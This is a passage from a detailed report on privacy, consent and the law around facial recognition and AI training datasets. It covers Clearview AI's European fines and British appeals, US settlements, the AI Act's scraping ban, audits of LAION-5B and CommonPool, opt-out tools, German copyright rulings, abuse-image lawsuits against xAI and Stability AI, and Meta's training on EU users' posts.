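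This argument covers only the biometric category. A picture of someone praying in a mosque may reveal their religion, and one taken in a hospital ward may reveal their health. Article 9 protects both kinds of information however the developer processes the picture. The argument also fails if the developer runs face recognition while cleaning the dataset, for instance to find and remove every picture of a celebrity. It fails too for some image generator add-ons that keep a person's face consistent across pictures by giving the generator a template from a face recogniser.

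If the argument succeeds, the developer still needs a legal basis under Article 6 but not the guest's explicit consent. She then has less control over an image generator trained on billions of pictures than over a small face recognition dataset, even though the generator may produce a picture of her.

### Fines and orders in Europe

Five European authorities have fined Clearview.

| Authority | Decision | Fine | Main order |
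|---|---|---|---|
| Italy | February 2022 | €20 million | Stop collecting, and delete data on people in Italy |
| United Kingdom | May 2022 | about £7.5 million | Stop collecting, and delete data on UK residents |
| Greece | July 2022 | €20 million | Stop collecting, and delete data on people in Greece |
| France | October 2022 | €20 million, plus €5.2 million in 2023 | Stop collecting, and delete data on people in France within two months |
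| Netherlands | May 2024 | €30.5 million | End the violations, with penalties of up to €5.1 million |

The Dutch authority found that Clearview had no legal basis for processing the photographs, since its business interests did not qualify as a legitimate interest, and that its templates broke the ban in Article 9(1). It also found that the company had not told people about the processing and had ignored two requests from people who wanted to see their data. The authority published the fine in September 2024. Austria's authority imposed no fine, but in May 2023 it ordered Clearview to erase the complainant's data and appoint a representative in the EU (EDPB, *Decision by the Austrian SA against Clearview AI*, 2023).

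The EU fines total about €96 million, and Clearview has not paid them. CADE's *Noyb files criminal complaint against Clearview AI over mass facial-recognition data scraping* reports that the company did not contest most of the decisions. France imposed its extra €5.2 million because Clearview had sent no proof that it had complied. The Dutch authority treated the violations as deliberate because the company had continued them after the earlier sanctions.

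Clearview's chief legal officer told TNW (2024) that the company had no office or customers in the EU, was not subject to the GDPR, and considered the Dutch decision "unenforceable". He is probably wrong about the GDPR, because Article 3(2)(b) extends it to companies outside the EU that monitor the behaviour of people in the EU, and several authorities have applied it to Clearview. He has been right so far about enforcement, because a regulator needs assets or staff within its reach, and American courts traditionally refuse to collect another country's public penalties. Clearview did not object to the Dutch decision and so lost its right to appeal, according to ABC News' *Clearview AI fined $33.7 million by Dutch data protection watchdog*.

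In October 2025 noyb filed a criminal complaint with Austrian prosecutors against Clearview and its managers. Austria is one of the countries where some breaches of data protection law are crimes. Prosecutors can pursue managers personally and use EU-wide criminal procedures, so an executive who travelled to Europe could face arrest.

### The British appeals

Clearview did appeal against the British fine. In 2023 the First-tier Tribunal, the lowest court for such cases, ruled that the Information Commissioner, the British data protection regulator, had no power to issue it. The tribunal reasoned that Clearview's work for its customers fell outside the regulation because those customers were foreign police and security agencies, whose own activities are outside it.

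The Upper Tribunal overturned that ruling in October 2025. It held that the exclusion protects foreign states, not a private company that sells them a service. It also read "monitoring" broadly enough to include automatically collecting and storing data about people for possible later use. It sent the case back to the lower tribunal, which still had to decide whether Clearview had broken the law.

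Clearview took the question of jurisdiction to the Court of Appeal, which heard the case from 19 to 21 October 2026. *Clearview AI faces Court of Appeal test of 7.5m pound UK fine* (Rijo, 2026) describes the dispute from the written argument of Privacy International, a charity that supports the Commissioner. The charity argues that the appeal fails at once if the judges find that Clearview itself monitors people in Britain, because Clearview does not claim immunity for its own activities. If only its customers do the monitoring, the judges must decide whether Clearview's processing "relates to" that monitoring and, if so, whether working for foreign governments takes the company outside the regulation.

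Clearview denies that it monitors anyone's behaviour and argues that an order to delete data could end its business (Burt, 2026, *Clearview AI spars with UK ICO over facial recognition as monitoring*). The second argument is somewhat plausible, because a company that does not know who is in its photographs cannot reliably identify the British people in them and might have to delete far more than the order covers. But this difficulty arises from collecting everyone's picture without asking, so it is a weak reason to let the collection continue.

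### The American settlements

In the United States, the people depicted sued Clearview themselves. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) settled its Illinois case in May 2022. The settlement permanently bars Clearview from giving private companies access to its database except in compliance with the Illinois biometric law. Clearview also had to let Illinois residents opt out of appearing in its search results by uploading a photograph of themselves.

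Another case combined eleven lawsuits on behalf of nearly everyone in the United States whose face had been online. Illinois residents had the strongest claims because their state's biometric law sets fixed damages. Residents of California, New York and Virginia relied mostly on laws about the commercial use of a person's name or picture. Everyone else had little more than a claim for unjust enrichment, which argues that Clearview should hand over money it had made unfairly at their expense.

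Clearview could not pay a large judgment, so the two sides agreed that the class would instead receive the value of a 23% stake in the company if it went public, merged or sold itself. A retired judge, appointed by the court as settlement master, could instead sell the class's right to that payment or demand 17% of Clearview's revenue since the final approval of the settlement, if he did so by 30 September 2027. Each Illinois claimant would get ten shares of the money, each claimant from the other three states five, and every other claimant one.

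The class valued the stake at $51.75 million in January 2024. Lawyers would take 39.1%, and the administrator expected between 65,000 and 125,000 valid claims. At that valuation the average claimant would receive between $250 and $485. The administrator had to reach claimants through online advertisements and press releases because Clearview did not have their names or addresses. One woman objected that neither she nor four people she knew had seen any of these notices.

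Sixteen class members objected to the settlement, as did the attorneys general of 22 states and the District of Columbia. Judge Sharon Johnson Coleman approved it in March 2025. Two objectors, Robert Weissman and Rick Claypool, appealed with the help of the consumer group Public Citizen, and in July 2026 the appeals court set the approval aside.

The objectors complained that the settlement would not stop Clearview from doing what the class had sued over. Hamilton answered that a settlement is a compromise and that the nationwide claims were too speculative to justify demanding more. Clearview had copied only photographs that were already public, and the objectors could not name a case in which a court had ordered a company to stop on such a theory. The fact that the photographs were public had not given Clearview a defence in the Netherlands.

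They also argued that the stake might prove worthless. The court accepted the risk because the likely alternative was bankruptcy, which could have left the class with nothing. But it wanted the trial judge to look into Clearview's revenue before approving a similar deal.

The objectors' moral objection was that the class would earn more as Clearview scanned more faces. They quoted a law review article that described such settlements as "transforming victims into shareholders". The court called these arguments thoughtful but gave them little weight because the objectors had identified no statute that Clearview's current business clearly violated. It left the balance between surveillance and solving crimes to legislators. The court may be right about its powers, but its ruling offers little to people who want to be out of the database and would instead be paid for staying in it.

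The objectors won because the class had not been adequately represented. Every class representative who approved the settlement lived in one of the four favoured states, so nobody had bargained only for the people who would get a single share. The court said it could not tell whether the ratio of ten to five to one was fair. It also saw a potential "red flag" in the fact that all eight original representatives had refused the deal and the lawyers had replaced them with four others. The case went back to the trial court, and the parties are free to negotiate another settlement based on equity.

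### The AI Act's ban on scraping faces

Since 2 February 2025, Article 5(1)(e) of the EU's AI Act has prohibited anyone from selling or using AI systems that "create or expand facial recognition databases" through untargeted scraping of faces from the internet or security camera footage. The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The ban has no exception for the police, although the Act allows them some live facial recognition in public places. Under the GDPR, each regulator had to work through legal bases and exceptions. The AI Act makes most of that unnecessary, and a company cannot avoid the ban by showing that the photographs were public.

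The ban also covers only faces, not voices, and only untargeted scraping, so a search for pictures of one particular suspect falls outside it. The European Commission's guidelines of February 2025 also exclude databases not used to recognise people, such as a set of faces for training or testing a model, if the people in the set are not identified. An image generator's training set is therefore outside the ban. A set like MegaFace may be too, although Article 9 of the GDPR could still apply to it.

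The Act also may not cover Clearview's present business. It applies to companies outside the EU when they sell a system there or when someone uses the system's output there. If Clearview, working from New York, copies pictures of Europeans and serves only American agencies, it may be doing neither. The GDPR is broader on this point because it covers the monitoring of people in the EU wherever the customer is.

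Finally, the ban covers only scraping. A developer could license portraits from a stock photo agency that owns the copyright and build a face search engine from them without breaking Article 5(1)(e). It would still need an Article 9 exception, most likely the explicit consent of each person shown, before it computed templates to identify them.

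## Audits of web-scraped image datasets: LAION-5B and CommonPool

Clearview does not publish its photographs, so most of what outsiders know about them comes from regulators and lawsuits. Many image generators, however, were trained on published datasets, which are easier to examine. LAION, a German non-profit, released LAION-5B in 2022 with 5.85 billion image-caption pairs, and CommonPool followed in April 2023 with 12.8 billion. The makers of Midjourney, Stable Diffusion and Google's Imagen have said they trained on parts of LAION-5B. People have downloaded CommonPool and its smaller versions more than two million times. Anyone with enough storage can search these datasets for people who never agreed to be in them, and several researchers have done so.

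### A list of addresses

LAION started from image addresses and captions that an American project had collected from the web. It downloaded each picture and used a program to check whether the caption matched. It dropped the poor matches and published only the addresses and captions of the rest, as CommonPool's makers later did. This account comes from a press release by Germany's Federal Court of Justice about a lawsuit against LAION, reprinted in *German Federal Court to Hear Landmark AI Training Copyright Case* (2026) by CEPIC, a trade association for picture agencies.

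Lee and colleagues point out that a curator who hosts no pictures avoids copyright claims over distributing them. When a host deletes a picture, later downloaders also can no longer get it through the dataset, as with Yahoo's list of Flickr links. By April 2025, 21.4% of the CommonPool links that Hong and colleagues tried no longer worked.

However, every developer who downloads the pictures becomes responsible for copying them. Lee and colleagues worry that developers don't realise this and assume that whoever published the dataset has already dealt with permission. Checking would be hard, because the table gives the address of the image file but not of the page that displayed it, and many websites keep their images on somebody else's servers. Lee and colleagues looked at the 50 web domains that supply the most English-captioned pictures to CommonPool. Content delivery networks, which store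 copies of other sites' files so that they load faster, supplied 27.1% of those pictures, and website hosting services supplied 18.6%. A developer can learn little about the website that used a picture from these companies' terms of service. Without the page, a developer also can't tell whether a picture of the wedding guest came from a newspaper or from an album meant for the couple's friends.

CommonPool's makers intended it for academic research and said they did not condone using it to train deployed models. But they released the table under a Creative Commons Attribution licence, which allows commercial use. The licence covers only the table, because they had no rights in the pictures.

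### Medical photographs, abuse images and children

In September 2022, a California artist who goes by Lapine uploaded a recent photograph of herself to Have I Been Trained, a website for searching LAION-5B. The site returned two pictures of her face that her doctor had taken in 2013 during her treatment. She had signed a form that let him take them for her medical file. He died in 2018, and she did not know how the pictures had got onto the web. One of LAION-5B's makers replied that the website hosting the pictures was responsible, which assumed that she could find the host and that the host would cooperate. A consent form limits what a doctor may do with a patient's pictures, but a program that collects addresses and captions cannot detect that limit.

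LAION's researchers had acknowledged that LAION-5B contained personal information, and had offered their search tool as a way for people to find pictures of themselves and ask for their removal. Hong and colleagues point out that anyone could use the same tool to gather information about someone else. LAION later took the search site offline, although the code is still available. It also published a notice about its data processing, with an email address for removal requests about copyright or personal data. The GDPR normally requires an organisation to inform each person whose data it gets from elsewhere, but if this would take disproportionate effort, the organisation can publish the information instead. As a German organisation, LAION cannot argue, as Clearview does, that the GDPR doesn't apply to it.

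David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory reported in December 2023 on his search of LAION-5B for images of child sexual abuse. Without viewing the images, he started with entries that LAION's own software had rated as very likely to be sexual, and used Microsoft's PhotoDNA to compare them with hashes of known abuse images. A hash is a short code computed from a file that lets a computer recognise the same picture without displaying it. Thiel found 3,226 suspected entries, and outside organisations confirmed 1,008 of them. The true number was probably higher, because the method mainly catches images that investigators have already catalogued and many links were dead by 2023. Thiel cautioned that a few thousand images among billions do not necessarily have much influence on what a model produces.

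LAION withdrew the dataset that month. In August 2024 it released Re-LAION-5B, after removing 2,236 links that matched lists from Thiel and child protection organisations. As with MegaFace, the withdrawal did not affect copies already downloaded or models already trained on them.

The cleaning also mostly targeted illegal pictures, while Human Rights Watch had been looking for ordinary ones. In June 2024 it reported finding 170 photographs of Brazilian children in LAION-5B, and in July another 190 of Australian children. Some came from family blogs or videos that few people had watched, and captions or web addresses sometimes gave the child's name or location. Human Rights Watch said it had reviewed less than 0.0001% of the dataset, which is fewer than 6,000 pictures. The findings prove that the dataset contains such photographs, but they can't be scaled up to estimate how many, because the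 researchers searched for children instead of sampling at random. LAION promised to remove the photographs that Human Rights Watch had found, but said that children and their guardians were responsible for taking personal photographs off the web, which doesn't help a child whose photograph a relative or a school posted.

### A random sample of CommonPool

To estimate how common such pictures are, Hong and colleagues downloaded a random sample of 12.8 million entries that CommonPool's makers had published. They did this in April 2025. The sample contains one in every thousand entries, so they could estimate totals by multiplying their counts by 1,000. They used software to read the text in the pictures and flag names, card numbers and other identifying details. The software made many mistakes, so they checked the flagged pictures by eye before counting them.

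To estimate how many résumés of real people CommonPool contains, Hong and colleagues searched the text in their sample of images for terms such as "curriculum vitae". This gave 3,770 results, of which 3,634 still downloaded. They discarded anything illegible, obviously fake or not a résumé, which left 805. For 168 of these, they found a LinkedIn profile or news article that matched the name and at least three other details, such as job title and graduation year. Scaled to all of CommonPool, the best estimate is 168,000 résumés of people they could confirm to be real, with a margin of error from 136,000 to 200,000. They cite the low end, "at least 136,000". That is cautious, because their search would have missed many résumés in other languages, and some of the other 637 may belong to real people who have no public profile.

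Most of the 168 résumés included a phone number, email address, street address or education details, and many had a photograph. Some listed a disability, a criminal record or religion, and a few included details of other people, such as referees' contact details or children's dates of birth. People who write their own résumés usually own the copyright in them, so the person described was usually also the copyright holder, and nobody asked her permission in either role. She may not have uploaded the résumé herself, though. The largest numbers came from servers belonging to Bing, Pinterest and SlideShare, and 20 appeared on more than one image host.

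The sample also contained credit cards, passports, driving licences and a picture of an unconscious child in a hospital bed, with a caption giving the child's full name and condition. Another picture showed a military document with an American social security number. An account in the same name had posted it on social media, but CommonPool's copy came from a different image host, so deleting the post would not have removed that copy.

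Photographs can also reveal where someone was. Cameras often write the date, location and owner's name into the image file, and CommonPool's download script extracts this information for every picture. About 102,000 pictures in the sample had a location field. In a random 5,000 of these, 28.6% had exact coordinates, which would mean roughly 29 million pictures in the full dataset have them. About 6% of the pictures with exact coordinates also had a full name in the file.

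### The faces that automatic blurring missed

CommonPool's makers did take a step to protect the people depicted. They ran a face detector called SCRFD over every picture and published the position of each face it found, so that the download script could blur those faces. Hong and colleagues estimated how many it had missed:

1. They took 100,000 random entries. SCRFD had marked at least one face in about 25,000 of them.
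2. They ran a second detector, Amazon's Rekognition, over the same pictures. In 1,445 of them it found a face where SCRFD had found none.
3. They looked at all 1,445. In 854 there was a real human face, 357 showed drawings or cartoons, and in 234 Rekognition was wrong.
4. They scaled up the 854. That is 0.854% of the sample, and 0.854% of 12.8 billion is about 109 million. The margin of error runs from 100 million to 119 million.

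The arithmetic is correct, and the margin of error is about what a sample of this size should produce. However, the number is a count of pictures, and one person may appear in many of them. It also doesn't directly measure consent. Some of the people are celebrities or paid models who agreed to be photographed for publication, though perhaps not for training.

The figure of 109 million is too low in one respect, because it leaves out faces that both detectors missed and pictures in which SCRFD blurred only some of the faces. Rekognition found more faces than SCRFD in about 3,000 pictures, but Hong and colleagues checked only the 1,445 in which SCRFD had found none. If the remaining 1,500 or so contained real faces at the same rate, they would add almost 120 million pictures. That rate is a guess, but group photographs probably contain more genuine missed faces than pictures in which only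 one detector found a face.

The number overstates how many people could be recognised. Most of the 854 pictures had faces smaller than 400 square pixels, or 20 by 20 pixels. Few people could identify a stranger from a face that small, and face recognition software would also struggle. Names are a better guide to the harm. Of the 854 pictures, 52 had a name in the caption or the picture itself, and 48 clearly showed a child under 13. Scaled up in the same way, these figures give about 6.7 million pictures with a name and an unblurred face, and about 6.1 million with an unblurred child. These two estimates are rougher because each rests on only about 50 pictures.

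Dead links add another uncertainty. If all 100,000 sampled pictures had downloaded successfully, the estimate of 109 million describes the full table. Someone downloading it in April 2025 would then have received about 86 million of those pictures, and someone downloading it in 2023 would have received nearly all of them.

The detector did fairly well. It missed faces in 854 pictures and marked faces in roughly 25,000, although some of those marks were wrong. CommonPool's makers had tested it beforehand and found that it detected 90.5% of faces, so they had reason to expect it to miss some. Because the dataset is so large, even a good detector misses faces in a hundred million pictures.

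Better face detection would not fully protect people, because anyone can switch the blurring off with a setting in the download script. With the blurring off, the published face positions make it easier to extract every face in the dataset. Captions can also identify people whose faces are blurred. Among 142 pictures whose text linked a full name to somebody's religion, race or sexual orientation, 139 showed a face. Blurring would have covered the face in 119 of them but left the name in the text.

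CommonPool's makers found that models trained on images with blurred faces scored about as well on their tests as models trained on the originals. This weakens the argument that developers of general image models need people's faces. It doesn't show that image generators can learn to draw faces from blurred images, because the tests measured how well models match pictures to text.

### Who can refuse

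People who find their images in one of these datasets, or want to keep them out of future ones, have a few tools available, but most were designed for other users.

| Tool | Who can use it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Spawning's search and registry | Anyone who finds a picture, including the depicted person | Developers choose whether to respect it |
| Email to LAION | Copyright holders and depicted people | Does not reach copies already downloaded |
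| robots.txt | Whoever runs the website | CommonPool's download script ignores it |
| Image tags | Whoever runs the server that hosts the picture | Each picture needs one, and a developer can override it |

The company Spawning created Have I Been Trained, the website where Lapine found her photographs. The site let people mark pictures for a "Do Not Train" registry, which Stability AI and the dataset platform Hugging Face agreed to take into account. Hugging Face, which distributes CommonPool, also connected its site to Spawning's search so that visitors could look for their own data. Spawning built the registry mainly for artists, but a depicted person could use it too. She would have to suspect that she was in a dataset, search for herself, and repeat the search whenever a new dataset appeared. Lee and colleagues object to such opt-out schemes because many people don't know that developers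 are training on their pictures. The objection forms that social media companies offer have the same limitation, and they cover only each company's own use.

The robots.txt file is older and better known. Common Crawl respects it when copying web pages, but the snapshots behind CommonPool end in 2022, before many websites had begun to block AI crawlers. Entries from websites that blocked them later are still in CommonPool. In a small version of the dataset, Lee and colleagues found 353,000 English-captioned entries whose hosts now mention Common Crawl's crawler in robots.txt, and for 88.8% of these entries the host bans it completely. CommonPool's download script doesn't check robots.txt. Even if it did, rules that mention only Common Crawl's crawler or GPTBot, OpenAI's crawler, would not apply to it, because it would not identify itself as either. In Germany a website can enforce robots.txt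 in court, except against scientific research.

Image tags are instructions that a server sends with a picture, and the download script obeys them unless the user tells it not to. About 51,000 pictures in the sample Hong and colleagues downloaded were unavailable because of these tags. A website owner who wants to keep scrapers away from everything must tag every picture. The script also requests the whole file before it reads the tag, so the owner still pays for the traffic.

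Lee and colleagues give the fullest measure of how often people say no through copyright notices, watermarks and terms of service. In a version of CommonPool with 128 million entries, they found copyright notices on 1.22 million of the English-captioned pictures that could still be downloaded, which implies about 122 million in the full dataset. They labelled 955 random pictures by hand and found watermarks on 11%. They also found that about 60% of the pictures from the 50 largest domains came from sites whose terms of service prohibit scraping.

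These are refusals by page owners and copyright holders. Tracing who owns a picture on the web is very hard, so Lee and colleagues treat whoever puts the picture on a page as its owner and assume that this person respects the copyright. The uncle who posted J.'s photographs on Flickr would count as their owner, and Lee and colleagues would record a refusal only if he forbade scraping, whatever J. thought. The study is sound for its purpose, but the 60% is not the share of depicted people who object. Far more of them might object, since a website has commercial reasons to welcome some crawlers and the person in the picture rarely gains anything.

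Sometimes the page owner's refusal protects the depicted person by accident. If the wedding photographer blocks crawlers to protect her business, the guest's face stays out of the next dataset. But the guest can't enforce the block herself or stop the photographer from lifting it.

### What a photographer can reserve

Under European copyright law, a photographer's refusal matters, at least on paper. A 2019 directive contains two exceptions for text and data mining. Article 3 lets research organisations copy works for scientific research, and copyright holders cannot opt out of it, according to heise online's *AI Training*. Article 4 covers copying for any purpose, but copyright holders can opt out with a machine-readable notice called a reservation.

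Robert Kneschke, a German stock photographer, tested these rules by asking the courts to prohibit LAION from copying one of his photographs. LAION had downloaded a preview of it from a picture agency's website in the second half of 2021, while building its dataset. The agency's terms forbade access by "automated programs, applets, bots or the like".

The Hamburg Regional Court dismissed his claim in September 2024 because LAION could rely on the exception for scientific research. The court added that terms in ordinary language might count as machine-readable. This encouraged photographers, but a lawyer told Law360 that the remark was not part of the judgment.

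The Hamburg Higher Regional Court rejected Kneschke's appeal in December 2025. It agreed that LAION had copied the photograph without permission, but held that both exceptions applied. Under the general exception, comparing a picture with its caption counted as data mining, so the judges did not have to decide whether training a model does too. The court was less sympathetic than the lower court about the agency's terms, and held that the notice did not count as a reservation because Kneschke had not shown that a machine could have read it in 2021. Open Future's *LAION Round 2* (2025) calls this the first substantial ruling on what a machine-readable reservation has to look like when someone collects data for AI.

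The court also accepted that LAION was doing research, even though companies use the results. It reasoned that an organisation that publishes its work openly has to expect everyone, including companies, to use it. Grünecker's *AI and Copyright* adds that those companies had no decisive influence over LAION. This reasoning is consistent, but it makes the reservation less useful in practice. A non-profit can collect a photographer's pictures despite her reservation and publish a list of where to find them. A company that then downloads the pictures for its own model needs to rely on the general exception and should respect her reservation, but she first has to notice the download.

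Kneschke appealed again, and the Federal Court of Justice heard the case on 3 September 2026. Zeitgeistish's *Fotos für KI-Training* (2026) gives 17 December 2026 as the date of the decision.

None of these rulings concerns the people in the photographs. Both exceptions limit only copyright, and under the directive the GDPR still applies to personal data. A person who appears in one of Kneschke's pictures can ask LAION to delete her data whether he wins or loses, and a win would give her no new right. The copyright exception for research lets a research organisation copy a photograph without asking or informing anyone, while the GDPR's research exception requires safeguards. A company training a commercial model would find it hard to qualify for the GDPR exception, according to Hong and colleagues.

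The general exception applies only to lawfully accessible works, and a court might find that Lapine's medical photographs did not qualify if someone leaked them from her doctor's files. But that objection belongs to the copyright owner rather than to Lapine, and the owner, perhaps the doctor's heirs, may never learn of the dataset.

### Pictures that no licence could cover

A photographer's permission usually settles copyright but not the consent of the person depicted, and it could settle neither in a lawsuit that survivors of child sexual abuse filed in California on 26 August 2026. They allege that xAI, the AI company owned by Elon Musk's SpaceX, trained its chatbot Grok on pictures of their abuse. The lead plaintiff, Jane Doe 1, was pre-school age when the abuse began. Her abuser made the pictures to distribute them, and they have circulated online since at least the early 2000s, according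 to CyberScoop's *Former sexual abuse victims say Grok used their images*.

American law bans child sexual abuse images whoever made them, and a child cannot consent to them, so nobody's permission could make a training copy lawful. Under copyright alone, permission would come from the abuser. In a lawsuit against xAI covering a class of thousands of people, the plaintiffs rely on Masha's Law, which lets victims recover at least $150,000 per violation. They also want the court to order the destruction of any illegal material that xAI holds, as The Star's *Child abuse victim sues Musk's xAI over AI-generated images* (2026) reports.

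The complaint makes two claims about Grok. The better-supported one is that Grok produced new sexual images of Doe, which the complaint says the Canadian Centre for Child Protection identified. The other, described in Daily Journal's *Survivor says xAI trained Grok on her childhood abuse images* (2026), is that xAI trained Grok on the original pictures and later on Grok's own abusive output. The argument for the second claim is mostly indirect. Grok's terms treat whatever people post on X, Musk's social network, as training material, and investigators have found pictures of Doe there, so xAI probably collected some of them.

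That is plausible, but the new images don't prove it. Grok can alter photographs that users upload, so someone who already had a picture of Doe could have made the new images from it, even if xAI had never trained on images of her. xAI did not respond to CyberScoop. In January 2026 Musk wrote that he was aware of "literally zero" naked images of minors made by Grok, which does not address the claim about training.

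The people suing Meta over facial data may have to show that Meta used their particular photographs. Doe has an advantage over them because the organisations that track abuse images already have hashes of the images of her. If the court lets the case proceed, an expert could compare those hashes with xAI's training files, as Thiel did with LAION-5B, but only if xAI has kept the files or a record of them.

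Another lawsuit in the same court makes a similar claim about Stability AI, the company behind Stable Diffusion. Three teenagers from Tennessee first sued xAI because people they knew had used AI tools to turn ordinary photographs of them into sexual images. In July 2026 they added Stability AI as a defendant, and two more women joined the suit. Their law firm, Lieff Cabraser, says that Stability AI trained its models on images of child abuse and released the models without adequate safeguards. Stability AI told NPR that any suggestion that safety was not a top priority was "categorically wrong", according to Michigan Public's *Class action suit against AI makers over deepfake child sexual abuse material* (2026).

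The training claim against Stability AI is backed by more public evidence than the one against xAI. Stability AI trained early versions of Stable Diffusion on parts of LAION-5B, and Thiel found abuse images in the full dataset. The plaintiffs would still have to show that Stability AI downloaded those images and that this contributed to what was done with their photographs. Doe cannot search xAI's training dataset because xAI has not published it.

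## Meta's training on European users' posts and the right to object

Since 27 May 2025, Meta has trained AI models on the public posts, photographs and videos of adult users in the EU, except those who object. Meta can contact many of the people whose material it uses because they have Facebook or Instagram accounts, whereas LAION had no practical way to contact the people pictured in LAION-5B. The objection form suits account holders but does much less for people pictured on someone else's account, such as a guest in a wedding photograph.

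### From the 2024 plan to the 2025 restart

In March 2024 Meta told Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC), its main regulator in the EU, that it planned to train its language model on content that adults had shared publicly. In June it announced that training would start on the 26th. The plan covered photographs and captions as well as written posts, according to Privacy Laws & Business' *Ireland, Hamburg DPAs take action on Meta's AI training model*. The DPC raised concerns, and by 14 June Meta had agreed to pause the plan.

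The DPC then asked the EDPB for a formal opinion, so that authorities across Europe would judge AI training by the same criteria. The EDPB adopted one in December 2024, and Meta revised its plan. The Data Protection Commission's *DPC statement on Meta AI* (2025) lists the changes, including clearer notices, a simpler objection form that works inside the apps, and filters on both the training data and the model's output. Meta announced the new start date on 14 April 2025 and notified users in the apps and by email. Anyone who wanted to keep all their posts out had to object by 26 May. The DPC did not forbid the training, but it required Meta to report in October 2025 on how well the safeguards were working.

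The consumer association of the German state of North Rhine-Westphalia asked the Higher Regional Court of Cologne on 12 May to stop the training. The court refused on 23 May. These were urgent proceedings, so Meta only had to show that its account of the facts was more likely than not, and the judges could not refer questions to the EU's Court of Justice. The ruling is final, according to Loschelder (2025), a law firm that criticised it. Germany's federal data protection commissioner called the ruling "unbelievable". Hamburg's data protection authority had announced its own urgent procedure against Meta, but dropped it after the ruling for the sake of a consistent European position. In August 2025 a court in Schleswig-Holstein rejected a similar application from SOMI, a Dutch foundation, because SOMI had waited too long for its case to count as urgent.

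### Legitimate interest in three steps

Meta relied on legitimate interest, a legal basis in Article 6(1)(f) of the GDPR, rather than asking users for consent. The EDPB (2024) notes that the GDPR does not rank its legal bases, so a company need not try consent first. The company must still pass three tests: it must pursue a legitimate interest, it must need the personal data for that purpose, and the interests and fundamental rights of the people concerned must not outweigh the company's. The EDPB's opinion explains how regulators should apply these tests but does not decide whether any particular company passes them.

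The first test is easy for an AI developer to meet. The interest must be lawful, clearly described and real, and the EDPB gives developing a conversational assistant as an example that may qualify. Meta told the Cologne court that it wanted to offer an assistant that could answer questions, plan holidays, and produce texts, pictures and audio, adapted to regional customs. The court accepted this and noted that a commercial interest can be legitimate.

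Under the second test, the data must help to achieve the purpose, and there must be no less intrusive way of achieving it just as well. According to the EDPB, using personal data is not necessary if a model trained without it would achieve the purpose. The consumer association Verbraucherzentrale NRW, which has published the judgment, suggested using anonymised data, synthetic data or people's conversations with Meta's AI instead, and argued that Meta should have to justify every item. The court found no alternative reliable enough and refused to set requirements that nobody could meet. The court was probably right that no developer can justify billions of items one by one. But Meta's argument about regional customs supports training on written posts much better than training on photographs of private people, because a model can learn how people in Cologne talk without seeing their faces.

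The third test weighs the company's interest against the effects on people and what they could reasonably expect. The EDPB tells regulators to consider, among other things:

- whether the data were public, and whether the person concerned had made them public;
- whether the person has any relationship with the company;
- whether the person knows that the data are online at all;
- how much data the company uses, and whether children are among the people affected.

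Mentioning a use of data in a privacy policy does not by itself mean that users can reasonably expect it. In 2023 the Court of Justice doubted that Meta's interest in improving its products could outweigh users' interests, because the processing was so extensive and users could not reasonably expect it.

The Cologne court partly agreed with the consumer association about what users could expect. It held that they had to expect AI training only on material they posted from 26 June 2024, the start date in Meta's first announcement. Other companies' web scraping did not change this, since Meta itself offers protection against scrapers. For older posts, the court relied on users' ability to make them private or object. The right to object is therefore much more important, because without it the court would have had little to justify training on two decades of posts from people who had never heard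 of AI training.

### How objecting differs from consenting

Under Article 21(1) of the GDPR, a person may object to processing that rests on legitimate interest, "on grounds relating to their particular situation". The company must then stop, unless it demonstrates compelling grounds that outweigh the person's interests or needs the data for legal claims. A company that relies on legitimate interest must offer this right, so Meta's objection form was partly a legal requirement. A company can also offer an unconditional opt-out before processing starts, with no reasons required. The EDPB describes this as an additional safeguard that can help a company pass the balancing test for legitimate interest.

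A company that relies on consent must get it before using the data, and silence does not count, whereas under a right to object the company may go ahead unless the person objects. A person can also withdraw consent at any time without giving a reason, but someone who objects under Article 21 of the GDPR may have to give reasons and can be refused. Iceland's data protection authority told users on Island.is that if they did not object, the processing would be "deemed approved". That describes the practical effect well but is legally misleading, since a user who never opened the notice has approved nothing. Meta's right to use the data depends instead on whether its interest outweighs the user's.

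People who objected before 27 May 2025 kept their posts out of Meta's first training run, while those who objected a year later could only affect later runs. Heise online's *Meta is allowed to use your public data* adds that even an early objection is of limited help, because other companies also train on public data.

### People in somebody else's account

If the wedding photographer posts the guest's picture on a public Instagram account, the photographer can keep it out of Meta's training by making the account private or filling in the form. The guest cannot keep it out, even if she has an account, because her objection covers only what is in her own account. The same would have been true of J. if his uncle had used Facebook instead of Flickr.

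Meta acknowledges in its privacy information that it may process data about people without accounts, for instance when they appear in a picture that a user shares. The guest's simplest remedy is to ask the photographer to object or to delete the picture. This works only if she knows that the picture exists, that it is public and who posted it, and if the photographer agrees.

She can also contact Meta directly through its separate form about information it gets from third parties. Meta has asked people who use the form for a prompt that made its AI reveal their personal information, with a screenshot of the answer. She can provide this only if the model has memorised something about her and she has found a prompt that reveals it. A photograph can be in the training data without ever producing such an answer. Under Article 11 of the GDPR, a company that cannot tell which data are about her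 may also refuse requests for access or deletion until she supplies enough information to find them.

To offer a form that covered the guest wherever she appears, Meta would have to search other people's pictures for her with face recognition, much as Clearview does for its opt-out in Illinois. That search would be far more intrusive than the training. Not offering such a form is therefore defensible, but that does not justify training on her picture without asking.

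The Cologne judges acknowledged that an objection protects a third person only if the account holder makes it. Accounts belonging to schools, nurseries and companies, they added, cannot object at all, so a class photograph on a school's page stays in the training data unless the school removes it or makes it private. The judges also recognised that adults post pictures of children, although Meta excludes minors' accounts and takes some precautions to leave out such data.

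They still ruled for Meta, because they thought that the harm to these third parties was fairly small. They had several reasons:

- The posts were already public, and anyone could find them through a search engine.
- Meta removes or breaks up details such as names, phone numbers and addresses before training.
- Information that appears only once in an enormous dataset probably won't reappear in the model's answers.
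- Meta promised in court not to reuse data in later training runs once someone had asked for its deletion, so its influence would fade.

These reasons apply better to text that mentions a person than to a picture that shows them. As heise online's *Cologne ruling* points out, Meta does not conceal the faces of people who are recognisable in photographs, and a face often identifies someone even without a caption. A person may also appear in hundreds of pictures posted by friends. The promise about future training helps only someone who has found the picture and asked. The first reason is the most convincing, since training exposes the guest to fewer new people than the original post did. But the photographer made her picture public, and under the EDPB's criteria that should count in the guest's favour.

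The court was ruling on harm, and it may well be right about that, because a single photograph rarely has a noticeable effect on a model. But the guest loses a say in whether the photograph is used for training. The judges had reasoned that having this say made training on old posts acceptable, yet they allowed the same training for people who did not have it.

### Sensitive information about other people

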